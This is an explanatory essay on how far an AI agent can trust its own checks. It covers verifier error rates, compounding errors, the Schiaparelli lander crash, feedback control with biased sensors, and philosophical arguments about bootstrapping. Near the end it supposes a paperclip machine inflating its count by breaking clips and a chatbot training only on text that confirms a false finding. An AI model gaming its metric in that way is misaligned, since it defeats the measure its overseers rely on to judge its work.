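# Reliability of self-verification in AI agents with error-prone checks

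## How a self-checking loop works and how its errors are counted

Self-verification is an AI agent's own check of whether its result meets the goal. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, and sees the outcome of each action before choosing the next. Agents write software, edit spreadsheets and search the web, sometimes for hours unsupervised, and they usually check their work before submitting it. The check can be the model's own judgement, a set of tests or an inspection of the finished files. If the agent finds a fault, it can correct it and check again. It stops when the check passes, but the check can be wrong, so repeating this process does not guarantee a correct result.

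### Generate, check, revise, stop

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a small software job that shows the whole loop. A web service has to wait for its database, so the agent must write a script that tries the database once a second and, when the database responds, prints a message and runs the next command. The agent writes the script, including a few lines of its own that split the database's address into parts. This script is a candidate, meaning a complete result that the agent could submit and that is either right or wrong. Before submitting, the agent tries the script on an address that contains a port number and gets an error message that no database called "db:5432" exists. The script has mistaken the host and port for part of the database's name. The agent replaces its own parsing code with an existing library, runs the script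 again to check that it waits for the database and then starts the next command, and stops.

The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects a candidate. In the database example, the agent does this itself by running the script and reading the output. In other systems, the verifier is a second model, a test suite or a proof checker, which is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) divides the loop into executing, observing, comparing and correcting, and emphasizes observing most. Some errors can be detected only by reading the result back in a different way. For example, Dastidar's agent edits spreadsheets with a software library that writes formulas without computing them, so a separate program has to recalculate the sheet before anyone can tell whether the numbers are right.

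Engineers call this kind of arrangement a closed loop, because the measured outcome of an action helps determine the next action. A toaster on a timer is an open loop, since it heats for two minutes whatever the state of the bread. A thermostat is a closed loop, since it measures the room's temperature and switches the heating on or off accordingly. *CyberCorrect* (2026), a framework for self-correction in language models, applies the terms of control engineering to self-correction: the model that generates the text is the machine under control, its errors are the disturbance, and the prompt that asks for a correction is the control input. Self-correction also shares a weakness of closed loops, which is that errors in the measurement affect the result. If a thermostat's thermometer reads five degrees too high, the thermostat will keep the room five degrees too cold.

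After a rejection, the agent can discard the candidate and draw a new one (resampling) or revise the candidate, as in the database example. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* that the two methods can fail in different ways. If the check rejects a correct candidate, a resampling loop wastes an attempt, while a revising loop rewrites the candidate and may break it.

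### If the check were perfect

The optimistic argument is easiest to state for resampling. Suppose each attempt has the same probability p > 0 of producing a correct candidate, regardless of earlier attempts, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate and rejects every wrong one. The chance that the first n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. The loop therefore stops at a correct result with probability 1, after 1/p attempts on average. If p = 0.4, the average is 2.5 attempts, and the chance that the first ten attempts all fail is about 0.6%.

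*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a theorem about software that a language model writes and a formal verification tool checks. The pipeline has four stages, from generating code to the final proof, and each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, so the expected total is 4/δ attempts. All of the more than 90,000 simulated runs completed the four stages. But the simulation drew the number of attempts from the same distribution that the theorem assumes, so it confirms the arithmetic but gives no evidence that a real model's chance of success stays constant on a problem it has already failed several times.

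If the verifier sometimes rejects a correct candidate, a resampling loop needs more attempts but still ends with a correct result. If it sometimes accepts a wrong candidate, the loop still stops with probability 1, and may well stop sooner, but it no longer stops only at correct results. *Don't Read the Log* (2026), which studies agents that generate video, derives a ceiling on the loop's success rate from this. A bad clip that the verifier accepts in the first round never re-enters the loop, so even a flawless repair method cannot fix it. One judge model in the paper accepted 25% of the failed clips in the first round, and its loop ended with a good clip in 75% of cases, in line with the ceiling.

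### Four error rates and pass reliability

Four probabilities describe a loop whose check and revisions can both go wrong:

- The false accept rate is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong candidate.
- The false reject rate is the probability that the verifier rejects a correct candidate.
- The repair rate is the probability that a revision turns a wrong candidate into a correct one.
- The damage rate is the probability that a revision turns a correct candidate into a wrong one.

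The first two concern verdicts and the last two concern changes to the work. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) keeps them strictly apart because calling an answer wrong does not alter it. One of its experiments shows why both the repair rate and the damage rate need counting. The model Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again when given a worked solution from another model, Mistral. Of its 81 wrong answers, 32 became right, a repair rate of 40%. Of its 419 right answers, 114 became wrong, a damage rate of 27%. Accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, even though the repair rate was higher than the damage rate, because Llama had started with five times as many right answers as wrong ones. In general, if a share s of the candidates is correct beforehand, revising them all once changes that share by (1 − s) × repair rate − s × damage rate, which is why repeated revision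 can make good work worse.

A person who receives the agent's result needs a fifth number, the pass reliability, which is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. People easily confuse it with the false accept rate, which is the share of wrong candidates that are accepted.

If 40 of 100 candidates are correct, a verifier with a false accept rate of 0.4 and a false reject rate of 0.1 passes 36 of the 40 correct candidates and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. These error rates are close to the averages Luo and colleagues measured for ten agents working through a command line. Of the 60 candidates that pass, 36 are correct, so pass reliability is 60%. With a false accept rate of 0.04, only 2.4 wrong candidates pass on average, and pass reliability rises to about 94%.

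| Correct among 100 candidates | False accept rate | False reject rate | Correct ones that pass | Wrong ones that pass | Pass reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 36 | 2.4 | 94% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 63% |
| 80 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 9 | 36 | 20% |

Eliminating false rejections (third row) barely helps. The last two rows keep the original verifier and change only the quality of the work it checks. Pass reliability moves from 90% to 20%, so a pass is much weaker evidence that the work is correct when the agent seldom gets the task right. In a resampling loop, these percentages also apply to the final output, and drawing more candidates does not raise them.

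Wu and colleagues measure how well a verifier distinguishes correct from incorrect candidates as 1 minus the false accept rate minus the false reject rate, which gives 0.5 in the first row. At zero, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect candidates equally often, so pass reliability equals the share of candidates that were correct before checking.

One remedy is to check twice and accept only candidates that pass both times. If the two checks err independently, the false accept rate in the first row drops from 0.4 to 0.16, an average of 32.4 correct and 9.6 wrong candidates get through, and pass reliability rises to 77%. If the second check always gives the same verdict as the first, pass reliability stays at 60%. Errors that tend to occur together are called correlated errors, and they also arise between the verifier and the generator whose work it checks. Dastidar offers limited evidence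 of this. A separately trained verifier led to the rescue of six faulty spreadsheets, compared with two when the model that made the spreadsheets checked them. These were single runs by a company testing its own product, and they do not separate the effect of the verifier's independence from that of its special training.

The error rates can also change while a loop runs. A generator that receives earlier verdicts may find wrong candidates that the verifier fails to catch. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a verifier that is reliable on isolated candidates can then accept wrong ones more and more often.

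### Why checking matters more in long tasks

Yann LeCun (2024), then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a much-repeated argument in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* that language models cannot be relied on over long outputs. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The same formula applies to the steps of an agent's task. At e = 0.01, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and one of 500 steps less than 1%.

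The algebra is sound, but its assumptions are disputed. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be undone. LeCun has been open about assuming independence. He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, and slides from September 2025 state it beside the formula, according to the trade site PPC Land.

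The usual reply disputes the third assumption. If the agent checks each step and repairs any errors it finds before going on, an error remains only if the verifier misses it or the repair fails. Suppose the verifier catches 90% of errors and the agent repairs 90% of those. Then 81% of errors are removed, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.19%, and 100 steps succeed with probability 0.9981^100, about 83%. The probability of success drops to one half after roughly 365 steps instead of 69.

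That calculation leaves out false rejections, which Dastidar's version of the formula includes. They matter a good deal when most steps are already correct. If the verifier also rejects 10% of correct steps, and the needless correction breaks one in ten of those, the agent damages about 1% of its correct steps. This outweighs what it gains by repairing bad steps, so success over 100 steps falls to about 31%, below the 37% of an agent that never checks.

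Measured recovery has also been well short of 81%. Dastidar's spreadsheet verifier raised no false alarms in 357 correct results, but it caught only 8 of 40 errors, and the agent repaired 6 of the 40 (15%). *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps in tasks with many rounds of tool use. Recovery of 15% to 19% would raise the success rate in the example only from 37% to 43% or 44%, though neither result comes from a hundred-step task with a 1% error rate, and stronger models may do better.

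Agents often fail to act on evidence of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. These figures can't be used to calculate a repair rate, because the sample leaves out runs that a repair saved. They do suggest that giving an agent more evidence will not be enough if it ignores the evidence it already has.

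Both the 37% and the 83% assume that errors are independent, so an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. The 83% also assumes that the verifier always has a 90% chance of catching an error and the agent always has a 90% chance of repairing it, regardless of what happened earlier. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the first assumption in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Then they planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason in writing before they answer were largely unaffected.

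This does not change LeCun's figure, because a run in his calculation fails at its first error. It does matter for the reply, because an agent may fix a mistake and still have it in its record, where it can make the next one more likely. Dependence between errors can also raise the success rate. If half of all tasks have an error rate of 2% per step and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but 57% of hundred-step runs succeed without any repair, compared with 37% if every task had a 1% error rate.

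## The Schiaparelli Mars lander: feedback control with a wrong measurement

Control engineers dealt with faulty measurements in feedback loops long before language models existed, and one well-documented failure happened on Mars. The European Space Agency (ESA) launched the Schiaparelli lander in March 2016 to test entry, descent and landing before a larger mission. On 19 October, its computer calculated that the lander was below the ground when it was still several kilometres above it. The computer released the parachute and ran the engines for only three seconds, and the lander fell the remaining 3.7 km.

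### From a one-second fault to a crash

Schiaparelli tracked its movement with two main instruments. An inertial measurement unit measured the craft's rotation rate and acceleration. A radar, which came on late in the descent, measured the distance to the ground along the craft's axis. That distance equals the altitude only if the craft hangs straight down, so the computer multiplied it by the cosine of the tilt angle. To find the tilt, the computer started from a known orientation and kept adding the rotation that the inertial unit measured.

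The parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), and the craft began to swing violently. Its rotation rate exceeded 187.5 degrees per second, the most that the inertial unit could register. This condition, known as saturation, lasted about one second, according to *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues, 2018).

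*ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public report of ESA's inquiry, explains how this second of saturation led to the crash. While the inertial unit signalled saturation, the software calculated the craft's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the limit rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The result was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the craft were hanging almost upside down. The swinging soon died away and the inertial unit worked normally again, but the software kept adding correct rotations to a wrong starting point, so the error remained.

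The radar came on 56 seconds after the parachute opened and measured the distance correctly. Multiplying a distance of 5 km by the cosine of 165 degrees, about −0.97, would give an altitude of −4.8 km.

A software check then caught the problem. It compared the changes in altitude and velocity from the radar with those from the inertial unit, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had foreseen only one cause, a faulty radar. They had reasoned that the craft could not land without the radar, so they had programmed the computer to use the radar data anyway after five seconds, without checking the orientation.

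| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The computer triggers the parachute; the inertial unit saturates about a second later |
| 14:46:03 | The heat shield drops away |
| 14:46:19 | The radar comes on |
| 14:46:46 | The computer starts to use the radar data despite the failed check |
| 14:46:49 | The computer releases the parachute and the rear shell |
| 14:46:51 | The engines fire |
| 14:46:54 | The engines stop |
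| 14:47:28 | The craft hits the ground at about 150 m/s |

Each of the last steps followed correctly from the negative altitude. The computer was to release the parachute below a certain height, and the negative altitude met that condition. It was to stop the engines when the craft's estimated energy, the sum of a height term and a speed term, fell below a threshold. The large negative height put the sum below the threshold at once, more than a minute before the planned touchdown. The engines therefore ran for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the computer activated the systems meant for use on the ground, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) reports.

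### The checks that were missing

The inquiry recommended several plausibility checks that the software had lacked:

- The orientation must be physically possible. A craft hanging upside down could not have received radar echoes from the ground.
- The altitude must not be negative.
- The altitude must not jump from 3.7 km to a negative value within one second.
- The vertical acceleration during the final descent must not exceed gravity.
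- The measurements must roughly fit the sequence of altitudes and accelerations planned before the flight.

Any of the first three could have exposed the error. But a check alone would not have saved the craft, because the consistency check had already correctly rejected the data and the computer had continued anyway. Tolker-Nielsen therefore also asks for back-up modes for landing with degraded information. The inquiry board believed the craft might still have been able to land after the saturation, for example by using the radar to work out its tilt. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting an error and responding to it in failed runs of language-model agents.

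The checks made before launch had failed too. The engineers believed that the saturation signal lasted 15 milliseconds each time, but nobody had measured it when the unit was delivered. If the figure had been right, the landing would probably have succeeded. The mission also relied on simulations to show that the craft could handle the parachute opening. Both the main simulator and the bench for testing the electronics used parachute models that left out sideways movement and changes in the canopy's area. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own, more detailed model after the crash, many simulated descents exceeded the sensor's limit. This is a case of correlated errors, because the second test system could not reveal a mistake it shared with the first.

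ESA's Director General, Jan Woerner, said the agency would probably not have found the other weak spots if the saturation had not occurred and the lander had touched down safely.

### Why more correction does not remove a sensor's bias

Feedback reduces the effect of unpredicted disturbances. *Feedback control systems*, a Stanford engineering lecture by Boyd, gives the example of a plate that a heater should bring to 150 °F. If the heater's power is fixed in advance and the surroundings are 5 degrees colder than assumed, the plate ends up 5 degrees too cold. If the controller instead measures the plate and adds 10 watts for every degree of shortfall, the plate ends up only about 0.45 degrees too cold, one eleventh of the error without feedback.

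The same algebra shows what happens when the sensor is wrong. Let r be the target, y the true output and n the sensor's bias, so that the sensor reads y + n. The controller responds to the apparent error, r − (y + n). The loop gain L is the amount by which the output rises for each unit of apparent error, and d is an outside disturbance. Once the system has settled,

y = L × (r − y − n) + d.

Collecting the terms in y and dividing by 1 + L gives

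y = L/(1 + L) × (r − n) + d/(1 + L).

A large gain makes d/(1 + L) small, which is the benefit in Boyd's example. But it also brings L/(1 + L) close to 1, so the output approaches r − n instead of r.

Suppose a room would be at 0 °C without heating, the target is 20 °C and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high. With a gain of L = 99, the room settles at 0.99 × 18, or about 17.8 °C. The table shows how the result changes with the gain. Its last column gives the effect of an open window that would cool the room by 10 degrees if the heating did not respond.

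| Loop gain L | Accurate thermometer | Thermometer reads 2 degrees high | Effect of the open window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18.0 °C | 16.2 °C | −1.0 degree |
| 99 | 19.8 °C | 17.8 °C | −0.1 degree |
| 999 | 19.98 °C | 17.98 °C | −0.01 degree |

At high gain, the window has little effect on the room's temperature, but no gain brings the room above 18 °C. If the thermometer instead reads 2 degrees too low, a higher gain can move the temperature further from the target. The room settles at 19.8 °C with L = 9, which is close to the target by luck, and at about 21.8 °C with L = 99.

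Engineers can remove the small shortfall that remains even with an accurate sensor by using integral control, in which the controller adds up the apparent error over time and keeps adjusting until that error is zero. Stanford's *Integral action* shows that the output then converges to its target. With a biased thermometer, the reading converges to 20 °C but the room settles at exactly 18 °C. *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias* (Chandrasekar and Bernstein, 2007) shows a related limit for systems with one input and one output: if both the heater and the thermometer have a constant unknown error, the usual controller designs cannot bring the output to the target. The controller receives the same 20 °C reading whether the room is at 20 °C and the thermometer is accurate or the room is at 18 °C and the thermometer reads 2 °C too high.

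The comparison with language models is loose, because a check returns a verdict of right or wrong rather than a measurement such as temperature. It does hold for repeated correction, because an agent that revises its work until a check passes moves that work towards whatever the check accepts.

Averaging repeated readings reduces random noise but not a constant bias. Suppose each reading is typically off by 2 degrees, with errors that are independent and as often positive as negative. The average of 100 readings is then typically off by only 0.2 degrees, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. If every reading is instead 2 degrees too high, the average is also 2 degrees too high.

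A controller can also reduce noise without explicit averaging, by responding less to rapid changes. The share of a disturbance that gets through, S = 1/(1 + L), and the share of a sensor error that gets through, T = L/(1 + L), add up to 1. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese point out in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that a loop therefore cannot suppress both at the same frequency. This is often tolerable in practice because disturbances tend to be slow and sensor noise fast, so designers choose a high gain for slow changes and a low gain for fast ones. This does not filter out a constant sensor bias, because a constant signal has zero frequency, where the gain is highest.

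### Correcting too late

Feedback can also fail when every measurement is accurate. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) notes that feedback carries measurement noise into the system and may cause instability. Strong corrections based on old information are one cause of instability.

Let x(t) be the error at step t. At each step the controller subtracts a fraction k of the error as it was d steps earlier:

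x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−d).

With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − k. The error dies out if k is between 0 and 2, although it changes sign at each step if k is above 1. With a delay of one step, x(t) = z^t is a solution when z² − z + k = 0. For k above 1/4, the two roots are complex numbers of size √k, so the error swings back and forth and its size changes by a factor of about √k per step. It dies out only if k is below 1.

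The table follows an error that starts at 1 and, in the delayed cases, was also 1 at the step before.

| Correction k | Delay | Error at steps 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | one step | 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 |
| 1.5 | none | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.13, 0.06, −0.03 |
| 1.5 | one step | 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.63 |
| 0.5 | one step | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.13 |

At k = 1, a correction removes the error immediately if it arrives on time, but makes the error oscillate forever if it arrives one step late. For a delay of d steps, the limit on k is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is 0.618 for two steps and 0.285 for five.

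*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) applies this mathematics to groups of language-model agents. The agents exchange claims while a verifier looks up evidence, so its corrections refer to an earlier state of the discussion. In one experiment, agents from six models estimated numbers whose true values were known. A separate program suggested a new estimate to each agent by subtracting half of the agent's error, using either the current error or the error from five rounds earlier. According to the equation, correcting by half the error is stable without delay but unstable with a delay of five rounds.

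The results matched. With the delay, the average estimate swung clearly above and below the true value in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 4% without it. Qwen3.6-35B's estimates varied almost five times as much over time with the delay as without it.

But the prompt had told the agents to follow the suggestions and their peers and to use no outside knowledge. Itkin acknowledges that "the update law is imposed by the experimental protocol". The experiment shows that when a program calculates a delayed correction for language models, they can pass on both the correction and the resulting instability. It gives no evidence that ordinary fact-checking follows the same equation.

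A second experiment was closer to ordinary checking. Agents answered 400 factual questions alongside four fixed peers that gave wrong answers, and another copy of the model checked the agents' answers either immediately or five rounds late. The results could not show whether the delay made the errors fluctuate more or less, mainly because agents often declined to answer, which is neither right nor wrong.

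There is also a theoretical reason to expect the two experiments to differ, since an estimate can overshoot the true number but an answer can at best be correct. Itkin analyses a version of the equation in which the error cannot fall below zero. The error then dies out however long the delay, unless something keeps pushing the agents towards falsehood. In that case, the error can still rise and fall indefinitely. An agent that waits for its test results before changing anything has no delay of this kind, so wrong verdicts are a more pressing concern than delay for most of the loops in later sections.

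### Redundant sensors, plausibility limits and state estimation

Engineers have three common remedies for a wrong measurement, and each depends on some assumption about the error.

A second sensor can reveal a fault, but not which sensor has it. With three sensors, the system can go by the majority. The inquiry advised the next mission to make full use of its two inertial units. This helps only if the sensors do not fail together. Two units of Schiaparelli's type on the same craft would have saturated in the same second, because both would have undergone the same rotation. A different kind of instrument offers better protection. Schiaparelli's inertial unit also contained accelerometers, which registered the effects of rotation because the unit sat away from the craft's centre of gravity. After the crash, investigators calculated the rotation from those accelerations and found that it agreed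 well with the direct measurements.

Plausibility limits need no extra hardware. They work if the designer knows which values are impossible and the error produces one of them. They can catch a negative altitude, but any sensible limit would accept a reading of 22 °C in a room at 20 °C. Limits can also reject correct measurements. Schiaparelli rotated faster than its engineers had expected, so a limit based on their parachute model could have discarded correct readings when they mattered most. Limits based on physical law, such as a minimum altitude of zero, are less likely to do this than limits based on predictions about the flight.

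State estimation combines several measurements with a model of how the system moves, and gives more weight to the measurements it treats as more accurate. Aboudan and colleagues used this method to reconstruct Schiaparelli's descent from the inertial and radar data, and their trajectory agreed with the impact point visible in images taken from orbit. Because they already knew which second of data was bad, they could replace the saturated readings with a reconstruction and raise the typical error they assumed for the measured rotation from 0.01 to 10 degrees per second around the opening of the parachute.

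Combining measurements can make an estimate worse if the estimator has the wrong error for each sensor. Suppose one thermometer reads 22 °C with an assumed error of 0.5 degrees, and another reads 20 °C with an assumed error of 1 degree. The standard method weights each reading by one over the square of its assumed error, so the first counts four times as much and the estimate is 21.6 °C. If the first thermometer is 2 degrees too high and the second is right, the estimate is off by 1.6 degrees, while the second reading alone would have been correct. Schiaparelli's software was an extreme case, because it treated the calculated orientation as perfect and attributed every disagreement to the radar.

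### Can a closed loop improve itself?

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* (Gordon Seidoh Worley, 2024) argues that feedback also gives a system the potential to optimise itself. An open-loop system cannot respond to its results, so someone else has to improve it, which gives a person the chance to exercise judgement. In Worley's example, a paperclip machine that has feedback, and a design that can use it, can detect that it is producing too few paperclips and become better at producing them.

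Worley concludes that closed-loop AI is more likely than open-loop AI to threaten human survival, and proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems without a human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Worley guesses that the moratorium would make people perhaps 20% safer, but concedes that the line between open-loop and closed-loop systems is hard to draw. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, and a language model whose weights never change can still alter its behaviour through the text in its memory.

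Jordan Reynolds, commenting on the post, objected to the definition. Each word a language model writes becomes part of its next input, but Reynolds calls this merely autoregressive and argues that a system must also receive an evaluation of its output against some objective to control its behaviour. The same distinction appears in the feedback equation, where the controller acts on r − y − n, the apparent distance from the target. Without the target r, the controller could not tell from the output y whether to heat or cool.

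The distinction matters for agents because an agent that runs a test and receives the result "failed" has a separate signal of success, while a model continuing its own text does not. The line is not perfectly sharp, because a model can write a judgement of its earlier answer and then take that judgement as input. This also feeds back an evaluation, but the evaluation comes from the same source as the answer.

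Even a true evaluation does not lead to self-improvement in Worley's stronger sense. A thermostat corrects the temperature for years without becoming a better thermostat. Similarly, an agent that repairs a script has improved itself only if the result also changes how it handles later tasks. Reynolds adds that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s, with fixed limits on how far and how fast the controller may change its settings. Reynolds suggests starting from this engineering practice when deciding where to require a human.

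A system that learns from its evaluations will also learn from their errors. If the paperclip machine's counter includes broken clips, the machine can raise its count by breaking more clips. Another commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* described a chatbot that researches factual claims and then trains only on text that agrees with its findings. If the chatbot accepts a false claim during its research, it learns that claim, and the filter removes the true version from all later training data.

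## Roxanne's fuel gauge and Hume's regress: philosophical arguments about checking oneself

If a thermometer always reads 2 degrees high, rereading it will not reveal the error. Philosophers have studied the general question of whether a person can use a source of information, such as an instrument, memory, eyesight or reason, to establish that the same source is reliable. The best-known modern example is a driver with a fuel gauge, which Jonathan Vogel published in 2000 as an objection to a theory of justified belief.

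### Roxanne's inference

That theory is reliabilism. In its simplest form, it holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, restates Vogel's example. Roxanne's fuel gauge is in fact reliable, but she has never tested it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. She reads it on many days and reasons as follows:

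1. The gauge reads F.
2. The tank is full.
3. So the reading matches the contents of the tank today.
4. (After many such days) The reading has matched every time I looked.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

She reasons the same way on days when the gauge reads a half or a quarter. Every step seems justified under reliabilism. Step 1 is justified because Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, and step 2 because the gauge is. Steps 3 and 4 follow by logic. Step 5 generalises from observed cases, and such induction is also a reliable way of forming beliefs. Yet Roxanne has never checked the gauge against anything else. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and concluded that a theory that permits it must be mistaken.

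Titelbaum shows that the problem arises even without induction. If Roxanne knows from the start that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, a single match logically implies that it is reliable. She could then establish its reliability by looking at the dashboard once.

Some philosophers would stop the inference at step 3 because they reject closure, the principle that whatever follows logically from a set of justified beliefs is also justified. On one such view, justification depends on which alternatives are under consideration. When Roxanne asks how much fuel she has, the alternatives are a full tank with a reading of F, a half-full tank with a reading of a half, and so on. When she asks whether the gauge is reliable, they also include mismatches between the tank and the gauge, which the reading does not rule out. Oddly, this view implies that Roxanne can be justified in believing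 that the gauge reads F and that the tank is full, but not in believing that the two agree.

Step 2 is the more obvious step to question, because it is the only one that introduces a claim about the tank. Roxanne can reasonably take the reading as the fuel level when she is deciding whether to buy petrol, but not when she is testing the gauge, because she would then be comparing the reading with itself.

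### Easy knowledge

If Roxanne had to know that the gauge was reliable before she could learn anything from it, step 2 would fail. In 2002, Stewart Cohen formulated such a requirement, that a source can give a person knowledge only if the person knows the source is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Cohen's criticism applies to any theory that drops this requirement, not just reliabilism. Such a theory lets people use a source first and then learn from its results that it is reliable, which seems too easy. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge.

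Another of Cohen's examples, which McBride discusses in *Zalabardo on Easy Knowledge* (2013), involves no repeated readings. Cohen's son wants a red table but worries that the one in the shop may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it is red, and a red table is not a white table under red lights. Cohen does not think this answer should satisfy the boy, because a white table under red lights would have looked the same.

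The obvious remedy is to keep Cohen's requirement and add that knowledge of a source's reliability must come first. But if that knowledge comes from a second source, the person must already know that the second source is reliable, and so on. Since nobody has infinitely many sources, the person eventually has to rely on one already used. James Van Cleve therefore argued in 2003 that theories without this kind of easy knowledge lead to widespread scepticism.

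Crispin Wright's proposed solution, as Titelbaum describes it, is that people are entitled to accept a few fundamental sources, such as perception, without evidence that they are reliable, but need evidence for every other source. Roxanne may then trust her eyes without such evidence, but not her gauge. This fits most people's judgement of the two cases, but it assumes that perception is reliable without showing that it is.

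### Checks that pass either way

Probability theory gives a simpler account of what is wrong with Roxanne's check. Let R be the claim that the gauge is reliable and E the result of a check. Bayes' theorem says how E should change the odds on R:

odds on R after E = odds on R before E × P(E | R) / P(E | not R).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the gauge is reliable divided by its probability if the gauge is not. Roxanne reads the gauge, takes the reading as the fuel level and then compares the two. They always match, whether or not the gauge is reliable, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same however many times she repeats the check. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid made the same point when he argued that it is ridiculous to try to find out whether a man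 is honest by asking him, since he will say yes either way.

A dipstick, a rod lowered into the tank to measure the fuel, would be a real check. Suppose a reliable gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time and an unreliable one 20% of the time. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable by 4.75, and three agreements multiply them by about 107 if the errors on different days are independent. If Roxanne started with even odds, three agreements would make her 99% confident in the gauge.

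Roxanne could also learn from the readings themselves if she knew how the car had been used. A gauge that still reads F after 500 km of driving is probably stuck. Titelbaum rules this out by supposing her brother drives the car or adds fuel every day, so no pattern in the readings would be informative.

A reliabilist can dispute which evidence goes into the formula. If the gauge is reliable and justifies Roxanne's belief that the tank is full, her evidence seems to include the fact that it is full. An F reading together with a full tank is more probable if the gauge is reliable than if it is broken, so the ratio is above 1. The arithmetic is correct, but Roxanne concluded that the tank was full only by assuming that the reading was accurate.

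Jonathan Weisberg based a rule on this observation in 2010. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Weisberg calls the fault epistemic feedback. It occurs when an argument's intermediate conclusions make its final conclusion more probable than the original premises do. Roxanne's premises are the readings, which leave the gauge's reliability as uncertain as before. Her intermediate conclusions are the fuel levels, which appear to support its reliability. But she derived the levels from the readings, so they add no evidence beyond what the readings already gave her.

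Ludwig Wittgenstein gave an even shorter example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone unsure of a train's departure time checks it by picturing the timetable. Wittgenstein replies that the mental image can confirm the first memory only if the image can itself be tested for correctness. Otherwise the person is like a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. Wittgenstein was discussing whether a person could justify the use of a word by consulting an imagined table, but the newspaper example applies to any check that consults the same source again.

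A second copy of the same newspaper can reveal a smudged digit in the first, because the two copies don't share smudges, but it can't reveal a reporter's mistake, which is printed in both. Most pairs of sources lie somewhere between two copies of one newspaper and two entirely separate investigations.

Suppose a story is as likely to be true as false. A newspaper that investigates for itself would print it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. When the first newspaper prints the story, its probability of being true rises to 0.75. A second newspaper then prints it too, but there is a chance c that it copied the first. The likelihood ratio of the second report is (c + 0.9(1 − c)) / (c + 0.3(1 − c)).

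| Chance that the second paper copied | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability that the story is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 76% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 75% |

Even a 50% chance of copying removes more than half of what the second report would otherwise add. Correlated errors weaken any second opinion in this way, and the effect depends on whether the two sources share the particular error.

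### Can circular support ever be worth something?

In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) examined arguments that rely on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable, and his conclusions were mostly optimistic. His main example is perception. One could try to show that the senses are reliable by collecting many past perceptions and counting how many were true, but the only way to find out which were true is to look, listen or touch again. Alston argued that memory and reasoning are in the same position, so a person who refuses all circular support can't defend any basic source of belief.

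If reliabilism is right and the senses are in fact reliable, the circular argument can justify its conclusion. But Alston saw that it does not help anyone separate trustworthy sources from worthless ones, which is usually why people ask whether a source is reliable. A believer in crystal balls can say just as truly that, if crystal-gazing is reliable, its own record will show it.

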